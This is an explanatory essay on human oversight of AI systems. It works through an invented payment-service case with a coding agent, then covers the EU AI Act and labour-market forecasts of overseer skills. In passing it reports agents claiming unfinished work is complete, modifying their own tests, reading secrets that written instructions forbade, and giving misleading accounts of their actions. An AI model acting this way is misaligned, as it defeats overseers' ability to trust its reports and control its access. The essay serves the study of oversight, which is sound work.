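# Will there be enough people skilled in overseeing advanced AI systems?

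## What must a person do to oversee an advanced AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to detect and correct an AI system's failures, before or during its use. Examples include a radiologist overruling a program's wrong reading of a scan and an engineer trying to provoke dangerous behaviour from a new model before its release. Companies that build AI rely on this work as a safeguard, as do the hospitals, banks and software firms that use it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the law classes as high-risk. All of them depend on having competent people to do the work. Labour-market forecasters have long predicted that automation would raise demand for this kind of human judgement. Whether enough people have the right skills depends first on what the work involves.

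*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more strictly, as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to name the overseer, train them and give them a place in its structure. A colleague who happens to spot a bug does not count. The definition covers systems in use, but testing before release should count as oversight too, since a developer can still hold a model back at that stage.

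Oversight is harder when the AI system is an agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human input. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about such systems, excluding tools that only complete code as the programmer types. An agent reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Its overseer has to judge both the result and the actions that led to it, some of which leave no trace in the result.

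Execution is producing a first version of an output, such as code, a report or a diagnosis. Checking is judging whether that output is correct and fit for use. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each task as having one cost to automate and a separate cost for a human to verify, with people verifying only the tasks whose verification cost stays within a budget. A machine can therefore make execution very cheap while checking remains about as expensive as before. Checking is also only one part of oversight.

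### A payment service and its agent

In an invented but ordinary case, a company runs a service that charges customers' cards and pays refunds, and an AI agent writes most of the changes to its code. This week's change lets customers return part of an order for a partial refund. Four people at the company work on it: a team lead, the developer who runs the agent, a second engineer who reviews the change, and the engineer on call once it goes live. All four are workplace overseers, people who oversee an AI system as part of another job, as doctors and caseworkers also do. The company that built the model has a specialist overseer, whose whole job is to test, audit, monitor or investigate frontier models (the most capable ones of their time). Other specialists work for independent evaluators and public bodies.

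The agent's change contains a fault that could refund a customer twice. When a payment processor takes too long to answer, the code sends the refund request again. Programmers attach a unique label to each refund so that the processor recognises a repeat and ignores it. The agent's code makes a new label for every attempt, so the processor would treat a repeat as a new refund.

### Before the agent starts

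The team lead decides what the agent may access or change, which actions need a person's approval, and how much of the job to hand over at once. To do this, the lead must know the service, including where the live payment keys and card data are stored, and the agent's controls. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers doing this by setting limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete, and by drafting plans with the agent that split the job into pieces small enough to test one by one.

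Overseers can easily overestimate how much control written instructions give them. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which sets out a framework for supervising coding agents, one developer contrasts written guidance, which an agent may drop as its context fills up, with a hook, a piece of code that runs every time. If a lead only writes "do not read the live payment keys" in the instruction file, the agent may still read them.

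How much freedom an agent gets also seems to depend a good deal on who runs it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, a sample it does not present as representative. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they granted, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work, such as testing or security. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained. In a payment team, the kind of work would ideally matter much more than the developer, since the danger comes almost entirely from the work rather than from the temperament of whoever started the agent.

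The next task is testing before release, which starts with the specialist at the AI company. The specialist must know how such models fail and how to trigger those failures in tests, and must decide whether the model is fit to release and with which safeguards. A weak tester might pass a model that reports jobs as finished when parts are missing or broken. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often met this problem.

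Even a good tester leaves a lot untested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to an agent built for flexible use, and that testing behaviour over many steps takes far more resources than testing single answers. The specialist has also never seen this company's refund code. So the team lead needs to do a trial run on a copy of the service with no real money in it. The lead has to know which difficult cases to stage there, such as a slow payment processor, a cancelled card or two refunds at the same moment, because refunds that go smoothly will teach the lead very little.

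### While the agent works

The developer now runs the agent and watches it, checking whether it has understood the task, whether it is changing more than anyone asked for, and what each permission request would let it do. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. Agents usually provide plenty of information, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that plans, tool calls and reasoning text accumulate faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

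Many developers do not watch an AI agent while it works. The 17 whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely did so, and relied instead on hints of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small, quick jobs. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, so the habit may not be general. In a survey by Wu and colleagues a year later, 57% of developers said they watched the output and stepped in when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way.

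Developers seem to watch the agent least closely when they approve its actions. Suppose the agent asks the developer on the payment team for permission to open the file with the live payment keys so that it can run a test. The developer has to decide on the spot whether the test needs live keys, which it doesn't. If the developer says yes out of habit, the agent will read the company's keys, and nothing in the finished code will show it. Of the 105 developers in the survey who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among less careful reviewers the figure was 67%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

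Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The developers reported their own habits, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that awareness causes carelessness. Still, this is evidence against the idea that a course on AI risks would by itself produce careful overseers.

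The second engineer receives the finished change and has to accept it, send it back or reject it, which is checking in the strict sense. The agent has also written tests, which all pass because their stand-in for the payment processor always answers at once. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct, and *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that coding agents may modify their own tests. An engineer new to payments sees a label, a retry and passing tests, and approves the change, while one who has spent a weekend recovering double refunds asks where the code creates the label.

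Answering that question requires knowledge of payments, and the engineer must also have read the relevant lines. Developers differ widely in how much of the code they read. One person interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads and approves every line, because coworkers rely on that person to know exactly what the code does. Steinberger, a developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), no longer reads most of the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. If a reviewer sends a change back, the agent may alter other parts while fixing the fault, so the reviewer has to go through the whole change again.

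### When something goes wrong

Suppose the second engineer approved. Three nights later the refund total starts to climb, and the engineer on call must decide whether to switch refunds off on partial evidence or wait for more. The engineer needs to know what normal refund traffic looks like, how to halt refunds without halting all payments, and what an hour's halt would cost. Gaube and colleagues distinguish two obstacles to intervening. The person may be unable to act because they lack authority, skill, willingness or a correct picture of the situation, or the intervention itself may be unavailable, or too slow or costly to be useful.

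Asking the agent to fix the problem is risky, though tempting. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when given better context, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. An on-call engineer who doesn't know this may let the agent patch the live service and add a second fault to the first. The engineer also needs permission to switch off refunds, or the problem will continue while they try to reach someone who has it.

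The team lead then takes over again to investigate. The lead has to reconstruct what happened from the records, distinguish the fault in the code from the failures of control that let it through, and decide what to change and whom to inform. The records may not exist. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Asking the agent for an explanation is a poor substitute. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, and recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. A lead who skips that step will fix the label and close the case without finding out that the agent opened the payment keys. If the log points to a tendency in the model itself, the lead refers the matter back to the specialist at the AI company, who has to work out whether other customers face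 the same problem.

Evidence about these six tasks is uneven. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that earlier empirical work on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies of artificial verification tasks, and their own interviews provide the most evidence about reviewing finished output. Much less is known about how well people set limits, stop a system or investigate a failure.

### What makes an overseer effective

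Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
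- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that the mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

An overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, each to a degree that suits the context. The payment team could fail to meet any of these conditions. An on-call engineer without access to the switch lacks causal power, and a reviewer who has never handled payments lacks epistemic access. A developer facing the fortieth permission request of the day is short of self-control. A lead whose bonus depends on shipping by Friday may not have fitting intentions.

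On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. A company therefore cannot make its on-call engineer morally responsible for the double refunds just by putting their name on a rota. Gaube and colleagues worry about this arrangement, in which people are held responsible without the means to prevent harm, while everyone else believes that somebody is in control.

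Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a separate condition because it works through the conditions they do list. A competent person is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use causal power well. They say a person without competence is unlikely to be effective, if they can be effective at all. They expect training to help with all four conditions.

The framework intentionally does not define how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because the requirements differ between, for example, a factory robot and a university admissions tool. A count of skilled people gives only an upper limit on the number of effective overseers, because some of those people will lack the time or authority, and others will be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

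### Two kinds of expertise

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) name two groups who may have the knowledge that oversight needs: domain experts, who know the field well enough to judge whether an output is right, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Most workplace overseers are domain experts and most specialist overseers are oversight experts, but there are exceptions. For example, a hospital might employ a safety officer to look for gradual decline in its diagnostic software. That officer is an oversight expert but never works with a frontier model.

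Faas and colleagues ran workshops that give some idea of how domain experts do when they oversee an AI system without being trained to. Four groups of three, with backgrounds in computer science or psychology, had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that started from the system's strengths and weaknesses, such as looking for points it had awarded unjustly. The workshops were small and focused on participants' experience and what they wanted from the interface, so they do not establish how many errors either kind of expert would catch.

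The refund fault shows why a team may need both. An expert in AI failures would distrust tests that the agent wrote for its own code, but might not know that the label has to stay the same from one attempt to the next. An experienced payments engineer would know that, but might not think to ask who wrote the tests. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into several layers: people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns across many outputs and redesign the system, and people who enforce rules and contracts. Giving one person several of these roles saves money, but the roles can conflict. For example, the developer who runs the payment agent wants the feature finished, but is also the person who should stop the agent.

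### What EU law asks of an overseer

The AI Act splits the duty between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, consolidated to July 2026, obliges providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

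- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

*Recital 73*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints they cannot override. The team lead's hook is a constraint of this kind, unlike the line in the instruction file.

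*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text as of May 2026, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents immediately, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. The payment team would probably have none of these duties for its coding agent, because they apply to high-risk uses. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among those uses, and a tool for editing refund code is not obviously one of them. If the same company used AI to score its customers' credit,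 both articles would matter to it, though the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect.

Sterz and colleagues compared the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024 with their four conditions and found that they matched fairly well. The ability to override and stop a system corresponds to causal power and self-control, and the ability to understand it and interpret its output corresponds to epistemic access. The fourth condition, intentions, has almost no counterpart in the text. They also noted that Article 14 doesn't mention understanding a system's inputs, and they thought the requirement to "properly understand" its limits was so vague that courts would have to decide what it means.

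The largest gap concerns competence over time. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 specifies how a deployer should measure the "necessary" competence, how often, or what to do if an overseer's skill declines because the system now does the work that used to maintain it. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but say little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The choice of test matters because a training certificate would satisfy a checklist without showing whether the reviewer catches faults, which an experiment would measure.

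In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep overseers competent. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI. Their employers would also plant known errors in an agent's output, and an overseer who missed one would be given a break, different duties or retraining. In the payment team, that could mean slipping the faulty label into a change every few months to see who notices. Nobody would oversee a system whose approval benefits them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring overseers this closely is workplace surveillance and could be misused in performance reviews. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires a deployer to adopt any of these measures.

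## Which skills have forecasters said automation will demand, and how have the forecasts fared?

Forecasters have predicted since at least 2011 that automation would make human judgement more valuable. Most reached this conclusion by asking experts or employers what they expected, and few of their predictions are precise enough to test. Official employment projections are easier to test, and so is the narrower claim that jobs involving a lot of checking have grown faster than other jobs.

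One early forecast is *Future Work Skills 2020* (2011), by the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. The institute held expert workshops on the forces changing work, such as smart machines, new media and global connectivity, and listed ten skills that people would need over the following decade. The first was sense-making, the ability to grasp the deeper meaning or significance of what people express.

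The institute chose to forecast skills rather than jobs because many earlier predictions about particular jobs had turned out wrong. That is a fair complaint, but job forecasts can be checked because statisticians count jobs, and nobody counts sense-making. The list also gives no figure for how much demand would rise, so it's hard to think of anything that could have happened by 2020 to contradict it. It doesn't show how many people already have the skills, either. It is mainly evidence of what a group of well-informed people found plausible in 2011.

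### Thirty occupations and a statistical model

Bakhshi, Downing and colleagues (2017) used expert opinion to estimate which occupations would make up a larger share of the workforce in 2030, then worked out which skills those occupations had in common. They wrote the report, *The Future of Skills*, for the education company Pearson and the British innovation foundation Nesta.

They held one workshop in Boston and another in London in October 2016. The panels discussed seven trends, including technology, ageing, urbanisation and inequality, and then judged 30 occupations in three rounds of ten. For each occupation, the panellists said whether employment would grow, stay the same or shrink, whether its share of the workforce would change, and how confident they were on a ten-point scale. The first ten occupations were drawn at random. An algorithm chose the ten for each later round, picking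 those whose mix of skills made them hardest to predict from the answers so far.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to link the panels' answers to ratings of each occupation on 120 skills, abilities and areas of knowledge. The ratings came from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupational tasks, skills and activities. The model gave less weight to answers that panellists were less confident in. It could then estimate the chance that an occupation's share of the workforce would rise for the occupations that no panel had discussed, 772 in the US data and 365 in the British data.

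To get from occupations back to skills, the researchers looked at how the model's estimate would change if an occupation needed slightly more of one skill and the same amount of everything else. If f(x₁, …, x₁₂₀) is the estimated demand for an occupation with ratings x₁ to x₁₂₀, the importance of skill i is the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ across occupations. The sign of this average shows whether needing more of the skill tends to raise or lower estimated demand. Many standard methods measure only how informative a skill is about demand, and a skill can be very informative because demand for it is collapsing.

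Interpersonal skills, higher-order thinking and "systems skills" ranked highly in both the UK and the US. Monitoring (assessing the performance of oneself, other people or organisations to correct it) ranked tenth for the UK. Interpersonal skills such as teaching, social perceptiveness and coordination were especially prominent in the US results.

Bakhshi and colleagues were unusually open about how little they could predict. Only 9.6% of American workers and 8.0% of British workers were in occupations with a better than 70% chance of increasing their share of employment, while 18.7% of American workers and 21.2% of British workers were in occupations with a less than 30% chance. For the remaining workers, about seven in ten, the model gave no clear prediction either way. The researchers contrasted these results with earlier studies of automation, whose estimates of the share of American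 jobs at risk ranged from 9% to 47%.

Even so, the results depend heavily on the 30 occupations and on who took part. The forecast for American healthcare was lower than an ageing population would suggest, and the researchers say this may be partly because too few of the 30 were health jobs. In animal care, 94% of US workers were in occupations with a high chance of gaining share, while 77% of UK workers in the nearest equivalent group were in occupations with a low chance. Bakhshi and colleagues warn against comparing the two countries, and the groups don't match exactly, but it isn't obvious why the US would need more people to look after animals and the UK fewer.

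The researchers also tested the model by training it on some of the 30 occupations and predicting the others. This checks whether the model can reproduce the panels' opinions, but it can't show whether those opinions were right, and the forecast year, 2030, is more than three years away. The study also considers only the demand for skills, so monitoring's tenth place doesn't show whether people who are good at it are plentiful or scarce.

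### What large employers expected

Employers know more about their own hiring plans than a panel of outsiders does. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* drew on a survey of executives, especially heads of human resources, at some of the world's largest companies about the changes they expected between 2018 and 2022. Together, the companies employed more than 15 million people.

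Employers expected demand to rise for analytical thinking, critical thinking, and systems analysis and evaluation, much as the other forecasters did. But the Forum also listed ten skills in decline, including "quality control and safety awareness" and "technology use, monitoring and control". Employers therefore seemed to expect less need for the two skills whose names are closest to oversight, a year after Bakhshi and colleagues had placed monitoring among the skills with the best prospects.

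It isn't clear how much weight to give this. The Forum's commentary on the list discusses the falling demand for manual and physical skills, for managing money and other resources, and for basic installation and maintenance, but it doesn't explain the two items that matter here. Employers may have been thinking of workers who watch a machine on a production line, whose job a sensor could do. The second item also combines using technology with monitoring it, so an employer who expected less demand for one would probably have marked down both.

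The Forum's lists of occupations suggest that employers had different expectations for jobs that partly involve looking for other people's mistakes. They expected demand to grow for information security analysts and hold steady for compliance officers and risk management specialists, but accountants and auditors appear among the roles becoming redundant. Employers may have seen more of the auditors' work as routine, since the Forum describes the redundant white-collar roles as mostly routine and middle-skilled.

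A survey like this shows what large companies planned, and a company that expected to need less quality control may not have let any inspectors go. The Forum reached its best-known figures, 75 million jobs displaced and 133 million created, by extrapolating to large firms worldwide from the 0.98 million and 1.74 million that the surveyed companies expected. It advised caution about those figures and noted that the results might be different for smaller firms, or for health, care and education. A lot of workplace oversight happens in those three sectors.

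The forecast period also ended in 2022, just as ChatGPT came out. The executives expected machines to handle a little over a quarter of the hours spent on reasoning and decision-making by then, up from just under a fifth. Few of them were probably imagining software that drafts a legal memo or rewrites a payments system and needs someone to review the result. So the list of declining skills is weak evidence about the demand for overseers of modern AI, even if the employers were right about their own plans.

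### Forecasts since generative AI

More recent forecasters do expect people to review AI's work. Bardak (2026) wrote *Changing landscape of skills in the age of AI* for the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, with contributions from several other international bodies, including the International Labour Organization and UNESCO. Bardak concludes that as AI generates more content, people will use their cognitive skills less to create it and more to review and appraise it, supplying context, oversight and judgement. Bardak says they will need strong expertise in the area concerned to do this, along with some scientific and computational literacy, even in non-technical jobs.

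Of all the forecasts, this one comes closest to predicting demand for overseers, but it is a review of existing research and doesn't estimate how many reviewers employers will need. The evidence it draws on mostly shows that AI changes which tasks workers do. In a 2024 survey of 5,342 employees in 11 EU countries, 28% used AI at work. About a third of workers had stopped doing some tasks after AI was introduced into their jobs, and about four in ten had taken on new or different ones. In OECD research on finance and manufacturing, around half of employers said AI had created tasks that workers hadn't done before. Neither result shows how many of the new tasks involved checking AI's work rather than, say, writing prompts or cleaning data.

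Bardak qualifies the forecast in two ways. First, the outcome depends on how employers introduce AI and divide up the work, as well as on the technology. A hospital would need more radiologists if they reviewed every AI reading than if they reviewed only the doubtful ones. Second, Bardak says that people perform oversight and judgement better than AI "so far". If AI systems come to do the checking too, the forecast loses its basis.

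The British government's research includes numerical results. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Wickett-Whyte, Tulasiewicz and colleagues, 2026) began with a Delphi study, in which researchers collect experts' views and then ask the same experts to judge the ideas that emerge. The researchers interviewed 22 AI specialists from universities, companies, trade unions and elsewhere, and followed up with a survey. The specialists agreed that professionals outside AI should understand its basic logic well enough to monitor whether its outputs are valid and trustworthy. This directly supports the idea that workplace overseers need some technical knowledge, though the specialists already have that knowledge and might be expected to value it.

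The researchers also analysed 448,484 British job advertisements from 2021 to 2023 that asked for AI skills. They classed 118,017 of these as advertisements for AI specialists and 54,805 as advertisements for AI experts. Advertisements have an advantage over expectations because an employer who posts one usually wants to hire somebody. But they miss AI work that people take on in jobs they already hold, and they count vacancies rather than people. Vacancies fell in 2023, which the researchers think may reflect the wider state of the technology industry.

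They then combined the vacancy trends with an existing model of British employment called Working Futures and with patent data, which they used as an early sign of which technologies would spread. AI-related inventions rose from 5.2% of US patents in 2014 to 20.3% in 2023. They projected that British jobs directly involving AI could rise from 158,000 in 2024 to 3.9 million, or roughly one job in eight, in 2035.

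That is a 25-fold increase in eleven years, which is hard to reconcile with another figure from the same research. Wickett-Whyte and colleagues expect AI occupations to grow by 12.4% between 2024 and 2035 in a scenario adjusted for technological opportunities. Even at 12.4% a year, 158,000 jobs would become only about 570,000. The two figures must measure different things, and most of the 3.9 million would presumably be existing jobs that absorb some AI work. Depending on the definition, a marketing manager who starts using a chatbot every day might count.

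Bardak found estimates of the AI workforce ranging from 0.3% to 5% of employment, depending on whom researchers included and how they measured it. The British categories (experts, specialists and implementers) seem to reflect how technical a job is, so an engineer who builds a model and an engineer who tests it could easily fall into the same category. A policymaker therefore could not tell from the 3.9 million figure how many people to train for testing AI. The researchers do report shortages in technical AI roles and expect them to persist.

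### How accurate are job projections?

None of these forecasts has much of a track record. The closest thing to one comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes ten-year employment projections and later compares them with what happened. According to BLS's *Projections Evaluations Homepage*, these reviews are meant to help users understand the method's limits and to let the bureau examine its own assumptions. BLS projects how fast each industry will grow and how its mix of occupations will change. For example, a forecast of more hospital work raises the projection for nurses, unless hospitals are also shifting from nurses to other staff.

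BLS's latest *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which covers 2014 to 2024, reports that the bureau correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or decline 86% of the time. This suggests that the Institute for the Future was too pessimistic about job forecasts, at least for broad groups. But the 86% means little without a baseline, because total US employment grew over that decade and someone who had predicted growth for every group would also have been right fairly often.

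For earlier decades, BLS published such a comparison between its projections and a simple rule based on each occupation's share of employment. For 2006 to 2016, BLS beat the rule for most levels of education and training, though the rule did slightly better for jobs that require only brief on-the-job training. BLS's lead was small for highly educated work, the kind that most specialist overseers do. For jobs requiring a master's degree, BLS scored 0.39 and the rule 0.40, where a lower score is better. Its lead in that category was somewhat larger for 2004 to 2014, at 0.32 against 0.37. Overall, BLS had detailed industry data but improved only modestly on a very simple method.

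These comparisons also leave out 81 of 840 occupations, because the government revised its classification of occupations in 2010 and made them impossible to compare across the decade. Officials tend to redraw categories where the work has changed, so the missing occupations were probably harder to forecast than average.

Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that BLS often got the direction right but underestimated by a factor of two to three how much the mix of jobs would change. Its projections for healthcare held up well. Technology caused the worst errors. Despite early signs of demand for data scientists, BLS projected that their number would grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%. BLS also expected retail sales employment to stay stable, but it began to fall after 2014.

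The data scientist example seems the most relevant to AI oversight. The people who test frontier models work in a small, new occupation that depends on a fast-moving technology, much as data scientists did a decade earlier. An official projection for them might well get the direction right and still be useless for planning a training programme. The record is more encouraging for doctors, caseworkers and other workplace overseers, because their numbers depend largely on factors such as the age of the population. But even a good projection of the number of doctors would not measure how much of their time they will spend checking AI.

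Employment is also an imperfect test of claims about demand, because it counts the people employers hired and leaves out those they wanted but couldn't find. If competent checkers were very scarce, demand for them could rise steeply while their number hardly changed. The rise would then show up in wages or unfilled vacancies.

### Have jobs with more checking grown faster?

Testing whether judgement has become more valuable requires a measure of how much judgement each job involves. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) had a language model score all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET. Execution tasks, such as writing, computing, building or operating, score high. Checking tasks (which Gan calls evaluation), such as auditing, approving, reviewing or diagnosing, score low. An occupation's average score, with core tasks counted double, gives the share of the job that is execution, and the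 rest is checking.

The score doesn't depend on how difficult or repetitive a task is. A complex operation counts as execution even though a surgeon may never see the same case twice, and comparing a document with a fixed standard counts as checking even though it is routine. Gan had the model rate separately how much of each job AI could do. He found that checking made up a larger share of the work for underwriters and financial examiners than for programmers and mathematicians, who did more execution, although AI could do a similar share of the work in both groups.

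A language model did the scoring, so Gan checked whether people would agree with it. Four people scored a random sample of 200 task statements without seeing the job titles, the model's scores or each other's answers. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores.

People disagreed with each other much more than that figure might suggest. Two coders typically differed by about 24 points out of 100 on the same statement, and one coder's average score was 55.5 while another's was 74.3. With a benchmark this noisy, even a perfect measure would have reached a correlation of only about 0.89. Gan also set aside each of the four coders in turn and compared how well that coder and the model predicted the average of the other three. The model predicted it better all four times. Its scores are therefore a reasonable stand-in for a consensus of human readers,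 but they don't measure a true quantity, since no independent standard exists for how much checking a task contains.

There is some reason to trust the order of the scores more than their level. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI models with workers as judges of AI responses to occupational tasks. Workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the models' figures for the same responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. The problem looks much smaller here, because the models' task was different from Gan's and Gan's scores averaged within 1.4 points of the human coders'. Still, the claim that underwriters do proportionally more checking than programmers is safer than Gan's average of 62% execution for white-collar work.

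Gan then compared the scores with US employment in 323 groups of white-collar occupations. Occupations with more checking grew faster in every period examined, so a forecast in 2011 that jobs rich in judgement would do better than the rest would have been right. Ten extra percentage points of checking went with growth that was faster by about 0.9 percentage points a year from 2012 to 2016, 1.4 from 2016 to 2019, 1.0 from 2019 to 2022 and 1.4 from 2022 to 2025.

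They might have won for the wrong reason. The pattern existed well before generative AI, and Gan found no break in it after 2022. But the test could reliably detect only a change almost as large as the effect itself, so generative AI could have strengthened the pattern noticeably without being detected. Occupations whose tasks AI could help with, according to a measure from early 2023, had been growing more slowly than others for years. They fell behind faster in 2022–2025 than in 2019–2022, but not significantly faster than before the pandemic, and Gan doesn't attribute the change to AI.

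A more serious problem is that most of the growth gap lies between broad families of occupations, such as management, education, healthcare, computing and office support. Over 2019 to 2025, after allowing for differences such as how routine the work was, occupations with ten more points of execution had about 7% less employment growth. When Gan compared occupations only with others in the same family, the difference fell to about 1.4% and could not be distinguished from zero. Health and education grew while office support didn't, but within computing or healthcare, jobs with more checking did not reliably grow faster than jobs with less.

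The within-family result weakens the claim that employers have been seeking out people who can judge, but does not refute it. Some job families may have grown because their work requires a lot of judgement, and comparing jobs only within families would hide that effect. But the families also differ in education, regulation, exposure to remote work and the age of the people they serve, and ten families are too few to separate these influences. An ageing population, for example, needs more nurses and physiotherapists whatever happens to the value of checking.

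O\*NET has its own ratings for this sort of work, made by people rather than a language model. Gan combined the ratings for activities such as judging information against standards, monitoring, inspecting and coaching, and the combined rating predicted employment growth better than the new score did. Its correlation with growth from 2019 to 2025 was 0.41, against −0.22 for the execution score. A rating one standard deviation higher went with about 10% more growth over the six years.

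This result fits poorly with the World Economic Forum's list of declining skills, since white-collar occupations with a lot of monitoring and inspecting were gaining workers. It doesn't show that the employers were wrong, because their forecast also covered factory work and ended in 2022. Gan's combined rating includes coaching and guiding subordinates, so a high rating may simply identify managers and teachers. Employment figures can't show whether a given employee spends more of the day monitoring than before.

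Gan found that average pay grew faster in occupations with more execution. Ten extra points of execution went with about 1% more growth between 2019 and 2025. If employers had been competing for scarce checkers, we would expect pay to have risen fastest in occupations with the most checking. The worst-paid execution workers might have lost their jobs, which would raise the average pay of those who stayed without anyone getting a raise. Or skilled execution might have become scarce. Either way, the wage figures don't support the idea that the US was already running short of people who can check.

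Gan also looked for a more direct effect of AI by comparing the same occupation across industries. If AI replaces execution, execution-heavy jobs should have shrunk most in industries that adopted AI early. Between 2022 and 2025, these jobs fared worse in sectors where more firms had already used AI in 2017. However, the estimate for 2016 to 2019 was about as large, though too imprecise to carry much weight, and the result changed sign once Gan accounted for the use of specialised software. Another measure of early adoption, the share of a sector's employment in firms using AI, showed no effect in any period. A comparison of 198 narrower industries also found no clear effect.

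The most suggestive result comes from records of how people use Anthropic's AI models. Gan divided white-collar occupations into four groups by whether they were high or low in execution and in AI use. From 2022 to 2025, occupations high in both shrank by an average of 4.6%, while the other three groups grew by between 3.4% and 6.9%. Some of the gap remained when occupations were compared within the same family. But the usage records begin in December 2024, near the end of the period, so the job losses could have influenced AI use rather than the reverse. The finding also doesn't show that employers hired more people to check the AI's output. Gan says that testing this would require records of hiring and of who does which tasks, from firms whose use of AI was known before the change began.

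## Do the forecast skills match the work of oversight?

The forecast skills fit some oversight tasks much better than others. Interpreting odd behaviour and investigating failures call for something like sense-making. Forecasters and overseers mean different things by "monitoring", so that skill matches the task of watching an AI system less closely than its name suggests. The table pairs the six tasks from the payment example with the nearest skills in the forecasts or in O\*NET.

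| Oversight task | Nearest skill | What else the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Systems analysis | Knowledge of this company's data and of which controls really bind the agent |
| Testing before release | Systems evaluation, quality control analysis | Knowledge of how AI models fail, and of how many trials are enough |
| Watching the agent | Monitoring, operations monitoring | Sustained attention, and doubt about the agent's own account |
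| Reviewing finished work | Monitoring, quality control analysis | Deep knowledge of the subject |
| Stopping the system | Judgement and decision making | Authority, and access to the switch |
| Investigating a failure | Sense-making, troubleshooting | Good records, and knowledge of how AI models fail |

Systems skills match the work of oversight well, which counts in favour of the high ranking Bakhshi and colleagues gave them. O\*NET's *Browse by Transferable Skills* lists three: judgement and decision making, systems analysis, and systems evaluation. Systems evaluation means choosing measures of how well a system performs and working out how to correct it, which is a good part of a tester's work.

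### Sense-making

Overseeing an agent that behaves oddly takes something like sense-making, which the Institute for the Future defines as finding deeper meaning. Suppose the payment agent, halfway through the partial-refund change, starts editing the code that sends receipts. It may have found a real dependency, misread the request or lost track of the plan. The developer has to work out which by comparing the edit with the request and the agent's earlier steps. An investigator similarly has to work out how a rising refund total, a slow payment processor and a label that changes on every attempt fit together.

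However, the definition suits people better than agents. A colleague's explanation of why they edited the receipts code is usually decent evidence of their reasons. An agent's explanation is weaker evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues describe agents inventing tools that don't exist and misreporting what a real tool returned. Someone good at finding meaning in text could find plenty in an explanation that has little to do with what happened. The skill is useful if the overseer applies it to the record of the agent's actions and treats the explanation as one more output to check.

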